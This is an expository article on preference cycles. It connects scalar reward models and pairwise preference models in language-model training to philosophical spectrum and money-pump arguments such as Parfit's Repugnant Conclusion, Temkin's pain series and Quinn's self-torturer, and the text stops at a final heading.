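# Preference Cycles in Agents Trained on Pairwise Comparisons

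## What is a preference cycle, and what does a model learn from pairwise comparisons?

A preference cycle is a set of options in which an agent prefers each one to the next and the last to the first. For example, a person has a preference cycle if they prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. Philosophers and economists have long studied such patterns, mainly to work out what a rational person may prefer. The subject is now also relevant to engineering, because developers train language models (programs that generate text) on judgments of the form "this response is better than that one". Because each judgment compares only two responses, a large collection of them can contain a cycle.

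Two kinds of argument make preference cycles interesting. In a spectrum argument, a series of small changes, each seemingly an improvement, leads to an option that seems clearly worse than the first. In a money-pump argument, a trader takes an agent through its cycle of preferences, charging for every step.

### Preference, transitivity and cycles

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to an agent (a person or a group) and ranks one thing against another. The usual starting point is *weak* preference. An agent weakly prefers A to B, written A ≽ B, when the agent considers A at least as good as B. If A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, the agent *strictly* prefers A to B, written A ≻ B. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, written A ~ B. "Prefers" without qualification means strict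 preference.

Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. It implies that strict preference and indifference are also transitive. Acyclicity is weaker, since it rules out only cycles of strict preference, A₁ ≻ A₂ ≻ … ≻ Aₙ ≻ A₁.

An agent can violate transitivity without having a preference cycle. For example, imagine that a thousand cups of coffee contain from 0 to 999 grains of sugar, each cup with one more grain than the last. A drinker who dislikes sweet coffee cannot taste the difference one grain makes, so she is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups. She still prefers the unsweetened cup to the one with 999 grains. Her indifference is therefore not transitive, and neither is her weak preference. But whenever she strictly prefers one cup to another, the preferred cup has less sugar, so no chain of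 strict preferences can lead back to the cup it started from.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition of "cyclic preferences" covers the coffee drinker, because it requires only one strict preference in a loop of otherwise weak ones. From here on, "cycle" means a loop in which every preference is strict. The difference matters in practice because the coffee drinker might accept a swap between neighbouring cups but has no reason to pay for it.

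The same kind of imperfect discrimination can produce strict cycles. The encyclopedia gives an example from Schumm (1987), in which an agent chooses among three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is nicer and the other two colours seem equal to her. She prefers box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue one, again with the other colours seeming equal, which completes the cycle. Each preference depends on the one difference she notices, which is in a different colour each time. The red balls alone follow the same pattern as the coffee, since she can tell ball 1 from ball 2 but can't tell either of them from ball 3.

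Cycles matter for machine learning because scores cannot represent them. Suppose we want to give every option a score, so that A scores higher than B exactly when the agent prefers A to B. Numbers are ordered transitively, so this can work only if the agent's preferences are transitive. They must also be complete, meaning that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. The ornament buyer's three choices form a cycle, so no assignment of scores reproduces them.

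### Three consistent judges, one cyclic record

The ornament buyer has a cycle of her own. A record of choices can also contain one when nobody behind it does. The Marquis de Condorcet published the standard example in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives it in its modern form. Let judge 1 rank three options A, B, C from best to worst, judge 2 rank them B, C, A, and judge 3 rank them C, A, B. Every judge has a transitive ranking. Now ask them about pairs:

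| Pair | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | A wins 2/3 |
| B or C | B | B | C | B wins 2/3 |
| C or A | A | C | C | C wins 2/3 |

If each question goes to a judge picked at random, A beats B with probability 2/3, B beats C with probability 2/3, and C beats A with probability 2/3. This is Condorcet's paradox, and the pattern in the pooled answers is a Condorcet cycle.

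The same figures can come from one person on different days. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a doctoral student who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places. Out of 30 offers for each pair, she picks the alumni center over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times. The student begins to doubt her rationality. The adviser explains that she teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the closer place. On any given day she ranks the places by distance, so her preferences that day cannot form a cycle. Two-thirds majorities that form a cycle are therefore not enough to show that a person has cyclic preferences, and a dataset that omits who judged, and under what circumstances, may lack the information needed to tell.

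### From judgments to a trained model

A common way of training a language model on preferences starts with a prompt and two candidate responses. A labeler, who may be a person or another language model, picks the better one. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student asking how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests a polite apology with an explanation. The other suggests telling the professor that the student was busy and that professors have to deal with it. The labeler picks the apology, and the prompt is added to the dataset with the two responses, marked as winner and loser.

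These entries record judgments that people make under instructions and time pressure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that two reasonable annotators may disagree, and that a labeler may reward confidence in a wrong answer. Any method of learning from such data has to allow for the same pair sometimes getting opposite labels.

The usual tool for this is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one option beats another depends only on the difference between their two scores. Write r(A) for the score of response A to some prompt. Then

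$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

Suppose response A has score 2 and response B has score 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Against a response C with score 0, A's chance rises to 88%. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance. The predictions depend only on score differences, so adding 100 to every score would not change them.

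A *scalar reward model* is a learned function that gives each response one such number. It is often a language model with an extra output that produces a score instead of text. Training adjusts the scores so that the formula gives high probability to the choices labelers made, which amounts to logistic regression on reward differences (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). The developers then train the language model by reinforcement learning. It generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the updates favour responses that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

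The Bradley–Terry formula is simpler in terms of log-odds. If an option wins with probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0. A 60% chance has odds of 1.5 and log-odds of about 0.405. A 90% chance has odds of 9 and log-odds of about 2.197, and a 10% chance has log-odds of about −2.197. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of A beating B are r(A) − r(B). So if labelers prefer A to B 60% of the time, and no other data affect those two scores, the best-fitting gap between them is about 0.405.

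Preference strengths therefore have to add up. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A leads C by 2, whatever the labelers thought when they compared A and C directly.

### Weaker and stronger demands on the data

Bradley–Terry is a strong assumption. A much weaker one, *weak stochastic transitivity*, extends transitivity to choices that vary. It requires that if A is chosen over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, then A is chosen over C at least half the time. The Condorcet figures violate it, because A beats B and B beats C two-thirds of the time, but A beats C only one-third of the time. When no pair splits exactly evenly, a violation always comes with a cycle in the majority choices. When some pairs do split evenly, a violation can occur without a cycle, for the same reason that the coffee drinker has no strict cycle.

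*Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) states that the condition holds exactly when one can assign each option a number such that A's number is at least as high as B's whenever A wins at least half of their comparisons. The numbers rank the options but don't show how large the majorities are.

Data can pass this test and still fit Bradley–Terry badly. In the story by Regenwetter and colleagues, a second adviser picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. The ranking A, B, C agrees with every majority. But under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds for A over B and B over C add up to the log-odds for A over C. A 90% chance has log-odds of 2.197, and twice that is 4.394, or a chance of almost 99%, so no set of three scores can fit all three of the adviser's percentages.

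Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, list transitivity as a key assumption of the Bradley–Terry model and say that human preferences violate it in practice, when different attributes dominate different comparisons. This is the ornament buyer's situation, with accuracy, tone and length in place of red, green and blue.

### One score per response, or one probability per pair

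The main alternative to a scalar reward model is a *pairwise preference model*, a learned function that takes two responses together and returns the probability that the first is preferred. It does not need to score each response separately. It can return 2/3 for A over B, 2/3 for B over C and 2/3 for C over A, reproducing the Condorcet data exactly. A scalar reward model cannot do this, even with more data or a larger network, because no three numbers satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A).

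The pairwise model's ability to represent a cycle is an advantage if the cycle reflects something real about the judges, and a drawback if the cycle is an error nobody wants to copy. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) cites an argument by Munos and colleagues that a pairwise function is the better model of preferences in many cases, but allows that some data may come from a Bradley–Terry process. A pairwise model may still well learn perfectly transitive preferences if the labels are transitive.

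A method can belong to the scalar type without having a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization, a popular technique, adjusts the language model directly on the comparisons, but its training formula, as Zeng and colleagues derive it, still contains one number per response. In effect, this number measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the response has become than it was under a reference model. The comparisons the method implies are differences between these numbers.

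### An eleven-option chain

A numerical example will make the later arguments easier to check. Suppose there are eleven responses to the same prompt, x0 to x10. When judges compare each response with the one before it, 60% of judgments favour the later response in all ten comparisons. But when they compare x10 directly with x0, x10 wins only 10% of the time. In log-odds, each of the ten comparisons favours the later response by 0.405, and the direct comparison favours x0 by 2.197.

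The chain is an illustration with invented judgments and round figures to keep the arithmetic simple. The figures imitate a spectrum argument, with mild agreement about each step and strong agreement in the opposite direction about the first and last options compared directly.

The example fixes 11 of the 55 possible pairs, and weak stochastic transitivity fails however judges would settle the other 44. If it held, x2 would beat x0 at least half the time, because x2 beats x1 and x1 beats x0 at least half the time. The same reasoning would then apply to x3 and each later item up to x10, so x10 would also beat x0 at least half the time, but it wins only 10% of those comparisons.

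### Three questions to keep apart

Whether the *judgments* cycle depends on the data. In the eleven-option chain, they cycle by construction: the majority prefers x10 to x9, x9 to x8, and so on down to x0, but also prefers x0 to x10. We can't tell from the figures whether any individual judge has the same cyclic preferences, because 60 per cent could come from 60 people out of 100 or from one person who chooses that option 60 per cent of the time.

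Whether the trained model cycles depends on its form as well as its data. A scalar reward model fitted to the chain will have no cycle in its scores, because one of the eleven responses, or several tied, must have the highest score. Its scores will therefore contradict some of the majorities it was trained on, and it matters which ones. A pairwise preference model can keep the cycle. The language model trained with either one is a separate model, and its choices between options need not match those of the model that scored it.

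To profit from an agent's preference cycle, someone has to offer the agent a series of trades, and the agent has to keep accepting and paying for them without changing course. A reward model that only scores text makes no trades, but a cycle could cost money for an agent that buys, sells or books things on a user's behalf.

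## How can a series of small improvements end somewhere worse?

Spectrum arguments began as a problem about population. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines an outcome A in which ten billion people have a very high quality of life. Outcome B has twice as many people, and each of their lives is more than half as much worth living as a life in A. If the best outcome is the one with the greatest total of whatever makes life worth living, B is better than A, just as two bottles that are each more than half full hold more than one full bottle. C improves on B in the same way, and the series continues to Z, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. Parfit calls the claim that some such Z would be better than A the Repugnant Conclusion. He finds it very hard to accept and looks for a principle that avoids it.

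The book also contains a loop of only three outcomes, the Mere Addition Paradox. It starts with A again and adds a second group of people, whose lives are worth living but less good, and who have no contact with the first group. Parfit argues that the result, A+, is not worse than A. If the worse-off group then gains more than the better-off group loses, until everyone is equally well off, we get B, which seems better than A+. But B still seems worse than A. These three judgments are inconsistent, but they do not form a strict cycle, because A+ is judged only to be "not worse than" A.

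Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin used these cases against transitivity. Parfit never did, as Pummer (2017) points out in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*. Rachels devised a version about pain, and Temkin published an argument based on it in 1996, crediting him. Rachels (1998) then argued outright that "better than" is not transitive, while granting that transitivity has great appeal. Temkin's book *Rethinking the Good* (2012) is more guarded. According to Kraut's review of the book, Temkin insists that we must give up something we find obvious, but not that it must be transitivity.

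These arguments are about which outcome is better, all things considered, not about what anyone prefers. But a person who accepts every comparison in such a loop, and prefers whatever she thinks is better, has a preference cycle.

### The pain argument in three claims

The pain version needs only these claims:

1. For any pain, a slightly milder pain that lasts much longer is worse.
2. A finite series of such slight reductions in intensity leads from agony to mild discomfort.
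3. No length of mild discomfort is worse than a year of agony.

Temkin's example of mild discomfort is a hangnail. Each claim seems plausible alone, but together they conflict with transitivity. Pummer's formal proof goes roughly as follows.

- Let P0 be a year of agony. By claim 2, there is a list of intensities that starts at agony, ends at mild discomfort, and drops only slightly each time. Say it has *k* drops.
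- By claim 1, some longer period at the second intensity is worse than P0. Call it P1.
- By claim 1 again, some still longer period at the third intensity is worse than P1. Call it P2. Continue down the list to P*k*, a very long period of mild discomfort, which is worse than the pain before it.
- P2 is worse than P1, and P1 is worse than P0, so by transitivity P2 is worse than P0. P3 is worse than P2, so P3 is also worse than P0. After *k* − 1 uses of transitivity, P*k* is worse than P0.
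- By claim 3, P*k* is not worse than P0, which contradicts the previous line.

So either transitivity or at least one of the three claims is false. As worded here, claim 3 only denies that the discomfort is worse. Rachels and Temkin believe more strongly that the year of agony is worse than the discomfort, which completes a strict cycle. Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, calls people who accept all of these comparisons "cyclists".

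### How fast the durations grow

On an invented scale, agony has an intensity of 100, a hangnail 5, and no pain 0. Each step lowers the intensity by 5 points, the difference between a hangnail and no pain, so it takes 19 steps to get from agony to a hangnail. The table shows some of these steps under two assumptions about how much longer each pain lasts than the one before.

| Step | Intensity | Duration if it doubles | Duration if it grows tenfold |
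|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 1 | 95 | 2 years | 10 years |
| 2 | 90 | 4 years | 100 years |
| 5 | 75 | 32 years | 100,000 years |
| 10 | 50 | 1,024 years | 10 billion years |
| 15 | 25 | 32,768 years | 10¹⁵ years |
| 19 | 5 | 524,288 years | 10¹⁹ years |

The tenfold series exceeds the age of the universe, about 14 billion years, at step 11. In Rachels's original series, the durations grow a hundredfold at each of 25 steps, from one year to 10⁵⁰ years.

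Doubling gives less absurd numbers, but it makes some steps less convincing. At the last step the intensity falls from 10 to 5 while the duration doubles, so someone who measures pain by multiplying intensity by duration would call it a tie. Pummer notes that Temkin invites anyone unconvinced by doubling to make the pain three, five or ten times as long instead. Smaller steps can also help. With one-point drops and doubling, each comparison is easier to accept, but there are 95 of them and the hangnail lasts about 4 × 10²⁸ years. Making the steps more convincing tends to make the final duration longer, which makes it harder to trust an intuition about it.

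The table has the same form as the eleven-option chain when read from bottom to top. It starts with a hangnail, and each move up makes the pain much shorter but slightly more intense, which seems like an improvement. The series ends with a year of agony, which seems much worse than the hangnail when we compare the two directly.

### Can the series fail to arrive?

Binmore and Voorhoeve (2003), in *Defending Transitivity against Zeno's Paradox*, object that the claims do not contradict transitivity. They compare the argument to Zeno's puzzle about Achilles and the tortoise. Every time Achilles reaches the place where the tortoise was, it has moved a little further on, so it seems he can never catch it. The puzzle divides a short run into infinitely many stages, each shorter than the last. A series of ever-smaller reductions in pain might likewise go on forever without reaching mild discomfort.

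Suppose the intensity starts at 100, the first step lowers it by 5 points, and each later step lowers it by half as much as the one before. The intensities are then 100, 95, 92.5, 91.25, 90.625 and so on. Every pain can be slightly milder and much longer than the one before, and worse than it. But the reductions never add up to 10 points, so after a billion steps the intensity is still above 90. Transitivity implies that all of these pains are worse than the first year of agony, as we would expect, since they are all very long and nearly as intense. It doesn't imply that a hangnail could be worse than that year, because the series never reaches a pain that mild.

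In *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, Carlson traces the gap to an ambiguity in the first claim. It could mean that for every pain there is *some* slight reduction that a longer duration can outweigh. The size of the reduction may then depend on the pain, so the reductions can shrink along the series. Or it could mean that there is *one* slight reduction, the same for every pain, that a longer duration can always outweigh. On the second reading, 5-point reductions lead to the hangnail in 19 steps. If 5 points seems too large, reductions of a thousandth of a point lead there in 95,000. The steps don't have to be equal, provided that none is smaller than some fixed positive amount.

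Carlson finds the second reading just as plausible as the first, and that seems right. Someone who thinks a much longer duration can always outweigh a slight reduction has no obvious reason to add that the permitted reductions must shrink towards nothing. Carlson also replies that, even on the first reading, people can probably distinguish only finitely many intensities of pain, so a series of distinguishable steps cannot go on shrinking forever. The Zeno objection therefore does not defeat the argument, but it does show why claim 2 has to mention a *finite* series. Pummer's statement already avoids the problem because he fixes what counts as "slight" once for the whole series.

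### The self-torturer

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a man who, unlike anyone in the pain argument, has to live through one option to get to the next. He agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. At the start of each week he may try out the settings and compare them, after which the dial returns to where it was. He then either stays there or moves up by one setting. Each move up earns him $10,000, and he can never move back down.

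According to *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, the self-torturer feels no difference between neighbouring settings, so each week he seems to have a good reason to take the money. If he takes it every week, he reaches setting 1,000 after about 19 years, with $10 million and in terrible pain. He would then gladly give up the whole fortune to return to 0. He prefers each setting, with its payments, to the one before it, but he prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000, so his preferences form a cycle with 1,001 members.

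In *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, Voorhoeve and Binmore explain a flaw in Quinn's version of the story. They call the wearer Alice and imagine her visiting every setting many times and recording how it feels. Suppose two settings feel the same if her records for them are the same. If every setting felt the same as the next in this sense, the records for 0 and 1 would match, as would those for 1 and 2, and so on, so the records for 0 and 1,000 would match too. But she feels no discomfort at 0 and is in agony at 1,000, so at least one step must change how she feels, however small the increases in current are.

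This can be true even if Alice cannot detect every small difference. A meter that shows only whole kilovolts does not register most small changes, but if the voltage keeps rising, one small change will eventually move the reading from 0 to 1. Voorhoeve and Binmore also accept that Alice might be unable to tell any setting from the next when she tries them in succession. How setting 751 feels might depend on the current she felt just before, so two settings could seem identical when tried in succession and still differ in her records when she comes to each of them from 0.

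The cycle still occurs if the steps are perceptible. In a revised version, which Voorhoeve and Binmore take from an earlier paper by Carlson, each step makes Alice at most slightly less comfortable. In their hypothetical example, moving from setting 10 to setting 11 raises her chance of feeling slight discomfort at any moment from 18% to 19%, and her winnings from $100,000 to $110,000. Most people would probably take that deal. If every step is like this one, she still ends up at a setting she would pay everything to leave.

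### What makes each step convincing

In all of these series, one thing changes slightly at each step while another changes a great deal. Voorhoeve and Binmore think people handle such choices with a shortcut that the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Ariel Rubinstein described. A person first checks whether one option is better in both respects. If neither is, she checks whether the options are similar in one respect but not in the other. If so, she ignores the respect in which they are similar and decides by the other. She needs another rule only if these checks don't settle the choice.

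The shortcut can produce a cycle with just three options. In this example, adapted from theirs, an employer treats scores that differ by one point as similar. Her further rule is to choose the more intelligent applicant.

| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 6 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 |
| Carla | 4 | 2 |

Ann and Ben are similar in intelligence, so the employer chooses Ann for her experience. The employer chooses Ben over Carla for the same reason. But Ann and Carla differ by two points in intelligence and four in experience, so the employer can't ignore either difference, and the further rule favours Carla. The one-point differences in intelligence that the employer ignored in the first two comparisons add up to a difference that decides the third.

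Alice's dial works in the same way. Neighbouring settings seem similar in discomfort but not in money, so she chooses based on the money. She doesn't notice the pain building up until she compares the first and last settings. Voorhoeve and Binmore note that $9,900,000 and $9,910,000 may themselves look similar, so the payment would no longer seem decisive near the top of the dial. Larger payments at the higher settings would solve this problem. The shortcut also explains why the pain series multiplies durations by ten instead of adding a fixed number of years. A tenfold increase is proportionally large at every step.

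If this is the whole explanation, there seems to be reason to doubt the small steps, because each one depends on leaving something out. Voorhoeve (2008), in *Heuristics and Biases in a Purported Counter-Example to the Acyclicity of "Better Than"*, draws that conclusion about the pain series. But a person can also accept a step after weighing both changes, as in an example Parfit uses for a different purpose. In Hell One, ten innocent people suffer great agony for fifty years. In Hell Two, ten million innocent people suffer equally great agony for fifty years minus a day. Parfit grants that Hell Two is better in one respect, since each person suffers very slightly less. He still judges it worse, because the additional victims outweigh the missing day.

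Temkin's account fits this second kind of judgment. One of his principles, as Kraut reports it, is that a lesser benefit to many more people is generally better than a greater benefit to fewer, if the two benefits are not too different. Another is that a very great benefit to a relatively small number of people can be better than a very small benefit to almost any number. The same holds for harms. Ten people with very severe depression are a smaller evil than fifty, or if necessary thousands, with slightly less severe depression. Each further step is worse in the same way, but the series ends with a vast population who feel down once a month, which seems better than where it began. The two principles never conflict over the same pair, because the first applies to neighbours in the series and the second to its ends.

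A rule can take account of everyone's gains and losses in every comparison and still cycle. Parfit discusses one such rule while looking for a principle about population. It compares two populations by how much the people in each would gain, on average, if that population existed instead of the other. People who would otherwise never have existed gain the full value of their lives. Suppose that A has some number of people at level 100, B has twice as many as A, at level 76, and C has twice as many as B, at level 58.

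| Comparison | Average gain if the larger population exists | Average gain if the smaller exists | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 26 | 24 | B |
| B or C | 20 | 18 | C |
| A or C | 33 | 42 | A |

In the first row, if B exists instead of A, half of B's people lose 24 and the other half gain 76, for an average gain of 26. If A exists instead, each of its people gains 24. In the last row, if C exists instead of A, a quarter of C's people lose 42 and three quarters gain 58, for an average gain of 33. If A exists instead, each of its people gains 42. Parfit treats the resulting contradiction as an objection to the rule. The rule cycles because it doesn't give each population a single score. A population's average gain depends on the alternative, so C's is 20 against B and 33 against A.

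### Why this is not just the paradox of the heap

Many philosophers have suspected that spectrum arguments repeat an ancient puzzle, the sorites. A common version has two premises: a man with a full head of hair is not bald, and losing one hair does not make a man bald. Applying the second premise repeatedly leads to the absurd conclusion that a man with a single hair is not bald. Almost everyone agrees that the fault lies in the second premise or in the logic, even if they disagree about how to explain it.

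The steps in the two arguments have different justifications. One hair seems too little to matter, and the word "bald" has no sharp boundary at which it could matter. Under Claim 1, even a small drop in intensity makes the pain better in one respect, but a much longer duration outweighs this. Rejecting a baldness step therefore means accepting a surprisingly sharp boundary for a vague word, while rejecting a pain step means denying that *any* increase in duration, even a millionfold one, would outweigh a barely perceptible drop in intensity. Because that denial is a claim about how bad pain is, it needs an argument about pain.

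A spectrum argument can still face the puzzle when two things change at once. Pummer describes a version of the baldness argument in which the number of hairs increases while the area they cover shrinks. It ends with a man who is supposedly not bald, though his only hair is an incredibly dense ponytail growing from a square inch at the back of his head.

Pummer also constructs a pain argument that he does regard as a sorites. It compares every pain with a year of agony, rather than with the next pain in the series. At intensity 100, some duration of pain would be worse than that year, since two years of agony are worse than one. The repeated premise is that if this is true at one intensity, it is also true at the next lower one. The conclusion is that some duration of hangnail pain would be worse than a year of agony. This argument doesn't need transitivity, because it applies the same vague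 description, "can be worse than a year of agony", at every step. The original argument does need transitivity to join its separate comparisons, and Pummer accepts that the original is not a genuine sorites, though he thinks that anyone who believes claim 1 should find the new premise very plausible too.

The self-torturer is a harder case, because Quinn's version relies on neighbouring settings feeling the same, and that alone can produce a sorites paradox. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman argue that the puzzle does not depend on a sorites. Elson replies in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* that their argument fails even for the self-torturer.

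## Which part of a spectrum argument should be given up?

The pain argument combines transitivity with claim 1 (a slightly milder but much longer pain is worse), claim 2 (finitely many slight reductions lead from agony to mild discomfort) and claim 3 (no length of mild discomfort is worse than a year of agony). Claim 2 is hard to dispute once "slight" has a fixed meaning, so philosophers have mostly questioned transitivity, claim 1 or claim 3. Some argue instead that, at certain steps, there is no definite answer to whether the longer, milder pain is worse.

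### Giving up transitivity

Temkin traces the appeal of transitivity to what he calls the *Internal Aspects View*. On this view, an outcome's goodness depends only on its own features, and one outcome is better than another when it has more goodness. *In Defense of the Internal Aspects View* (Horta 2014) describes this as the traditional and more intuitive position. If a number can represent each outcome's goodness, then "better than" must be transitive, because "greater than" is transitive for numbers.

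Temkin's alternative is the Essentially Comparative View, on which the factors that matter in judging an outcome can depend on what it is compared with. Temkin (2014), in *Reply to Persson*, applies it to a series of very long lives. All of them include fifteen mosquito bites a month. The first also includes two years of excruciating pain, the second four years of pain almost as bad, the third eight years, and so on. The last life has no torture, only a sixteenth mosquito bite each month. When people compare neighbouring lives, they add up the pain and judge the life with the longer pain worse. When they compare the first life with the last, they deny that the extra mosquito bites can add up to outweigh the torture. If each way of judging is right for the pairs to which people apply it, all the comparisons are correct and "better than" is not transitive.

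Temkin thinks that transitivity may fail, and that two other assumptions may fail too. Most people assume that if A and B are equally good, they compare in the same way with any third outcome. They also assume that the other available options make no difference to how A compares with B.

A more practical difficulty is that someone choosing from the whole series can't find an option that nothing else beats. Handfield (2014), in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, points out that looking for one therefore gives her no guidance, so she might as well choose at random and risk ending up with the torture. Handfield finds this absurd and thinks that defenders of cycles owe another account of rational choice. The objection shows that the comparisons can't guide a choice among all the options without some further rule, though it doesn't show that any comparison is false. Money pumps,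 discussed in a later section, raise a similar difficulty.

### Fixed scores that still cycle

Temkin also argues that the Internal Aspects View rules out failures of transitivity. Suppose that X and Z differ in value and the value of Y depends only on Y itself. Then Y can be equal in value to X or to Z, but not to both.

Muñoz replies in *Sources of Transitivity* that it might not be possible to rank values like numbers on a line. Transitivity follows from the assumption that they can be ranked this way, together with two others: that the better option is the one with the higher value, and that an option's value stays the same whatever the alternative. These other two are enough for the idea that goodness is internal, and without the ranking assumption they allow cycles.

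His example rates the work of three philosophers.

| Philosopher | Depth | Elegance | Funniness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 10 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Ellie | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Fumi | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Dina has the highest total score and Fumi the lowest. But suppose the better philosopher is the one who wins on most dimensions. Then Dina beats Ellie on depth and funniness, Ellie beats Fumi on depth and elegance, and Fumi beats Dina on elegance and funniness. This is a cycle, even though the nine scores stay the same throughout. It has the same pattern as Condorcet's three judges, with dimensions of value in place of judges.

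Muñoz does not recommend majority rule as a theory of value, because it ignores how much an option wins by. Under majority rule, Fumi beats Dina by leading by a single point on two dimensions, despite trailing by ten on depth. He finds a different rule more plausible for spectrum arguments. In a spectrum of 100 populations, the first has 10¹¹ people with a quality of life of 100, and each later population has ten times as many people as the one before and a quality of life one point lower. If two populations differ by less than 99 points in quality, the one with the greater total wellbeing is better. Otherwise, the one with the higher quality is better. Each population then beats the one before it, but the first beats the hundredth. Populations 1, 50 and 100 are enough to form a cycle, because 50 beats 1, 100 beats 50, and 1 beats 100.

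Temkin once faced a decision with the same structure. He could have no fireplace in his house, a moderately comfortable one for $800, or a very comfortable one for $1,100. The extra comfort seemed worth another $300, and the cheaper fireplace seemed worth $800, but $1,100 seemed too much to spend on any fireplace. He compared the options by comfort when their costs were fairly close and by cost when their costs were far apart.

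This is also how the employer in the previous section chose between Ann, Ben and Carla. Voorhoeve and Binmore treat such a rule as a mental shortcut, while Muñoz treats it as a possible truth about value. We can't tell which it is from the comparisons alone, because the shortcut and the theory produce the same cycle. Nor can we tell from them whether an option's value changes with the alternative or stays fixed and has several dimensions. Muñoz suspects that this second difference is real, but he acknowledges the view that two theories of value are equivalent if they imply the same result for every comparison.

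### Mixing good and bad experiences

Someone who gives up transitivity to keep all the comparisons may have to give up other principles as well. Nebel first considers the reply that even if every outcome in the pain series is worse than some other, they are all bad, so we would at least know to choose something good instead. He then puts good and bad experiences in the same series, so this reply no longer works.

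- Life A contains a year of agony and enough ecstasy to make it neutral overall. Suppose that three years are enough.
- Each later life also has three years of ecstasy, but its pain is slightly milder and lasts twice as long. The last life, Z, has 2²⁵ years of very mild pain, or about 34 million.
- Each life seems worse than the one before. One of the early ones, D, has eight years of pain almost as bad as agony, and is surely bad overall.
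- E is worse than D, so E is bad too. F is worse than E, so F is bad, and so on to Z.
- But A, with its year of agony, seems worse than Z. So A must also be bad, which contradicts the assumption that it is neutral.

This derivation replaces transitivity with what Nebel calls the Badness Principle: if x is bad and y is worse than x, then y is bad. In another version, the first life has a year of agony and about 100 million years of mild pleasure. The last has three years of ecstasy and about 34 million years of mild pain. People who think mild experiences can never outweigh intense ones will call the first life bad and the last one good. But each life again seems worse than the one before, so by the Badness Principle the last life is also bad.

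A defender of Temkin would deny the Badness Principle. Temkin discusses a similar case about hair, in which each head has many more hairs than the last but a slightly less even covering. Each seems hairier than the one before, but the last has a bald spot six inches across. He suggests that "hairy" and "hairier than" have different criteria, so a tiny change in distribution might settle whether a head is hairy but can't by itself settle which of two heads is hairier. Nebel finds this incredible, because if extra hair can make up for a less even covering when we ask which head is hairier, it should also count when we ask whether a head is hairy.

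How much Nebel's argument adds depends on what "bad" means. If it means "worse than a neutral life", then the Badness Principle is a special case of transitivity. It says that if y is worse than x, and x is worse than a neutral life, then y is worse than a neutral life. Someone who rejects transitivity can reject the principle too. Nebel's argument from desire is harder to dismiss. He can understand how someone might have cyclic preferences, but not how anyone could want x, prefer y to x, and not want y.

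### Is a slight difference ever decisive?

Pummer argues that claims 1 and 3 are in tension even if we set transitivity aside. He objects to *hypersensitivity*, the idea that a slight difference in intensity can matter more than any difference in duration. Claim 1 denies this when we compare neighbouring pains with each other. Pummer thinks anyone who denies it there should also deny it when we compare each neighbour with some third pain. Suppose, on the 100-point scale from the previous section, that a century of pain at intensity 60 is worse than a year of agony. Then some longer period at intensity 55 should also be worse than that year.

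This is the repeated premise of Pummer's sorites from the previous section, which ends by contradicting claim 3.

A defender of Temkin would deny that the two kinds of comparison must depend on the same factors. On the Essentially Comparative View, duration can matter between neighbours but not in a comparison with agony. Muñoz's rule illustrates this. Population 99 beats population 1, because they differ by only 98 points in quality. Population 100 is one point lower in quality than population 99, and that is enough to make it lose to population 1, however many people we add to it. Yet population 100 beats population 99, because its greater numbers outweigh the one-point difference between them.

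Pummer considers the objection that his link between the two kinds of comparison is plausible only because transitivity is. He replies that the idea that we should treat like cases alike supports the link independently, and that the link covers only cases in which the third option is slightly milder and much longer than the second. He concludes that the spectrum argument gives only a weak reason to reject transitivity.

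Keeping transitivity and rejecting claim 1 also leads to hypersensitivity, because some slight reduction in intensity must then be worth any increase in duration. One explanation is that the badness of a pain approaches a ceiling as the pain gets longer. Pummer uses a gamble suggested by Caspar Hare to show how strange that would be. You choose between two bets on a fair coin. In the first, heads means you die at once and tails means you suffer for a very long time and then die. In the second, heads means you eat a candy bar before dying and tails means you suffer for vastly longer. If the badness of the shorter suffering is already close enough to the ceiling, you should choose the second bet for the sake of the candy bar.

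### Odd-numbered and even-numbered pains

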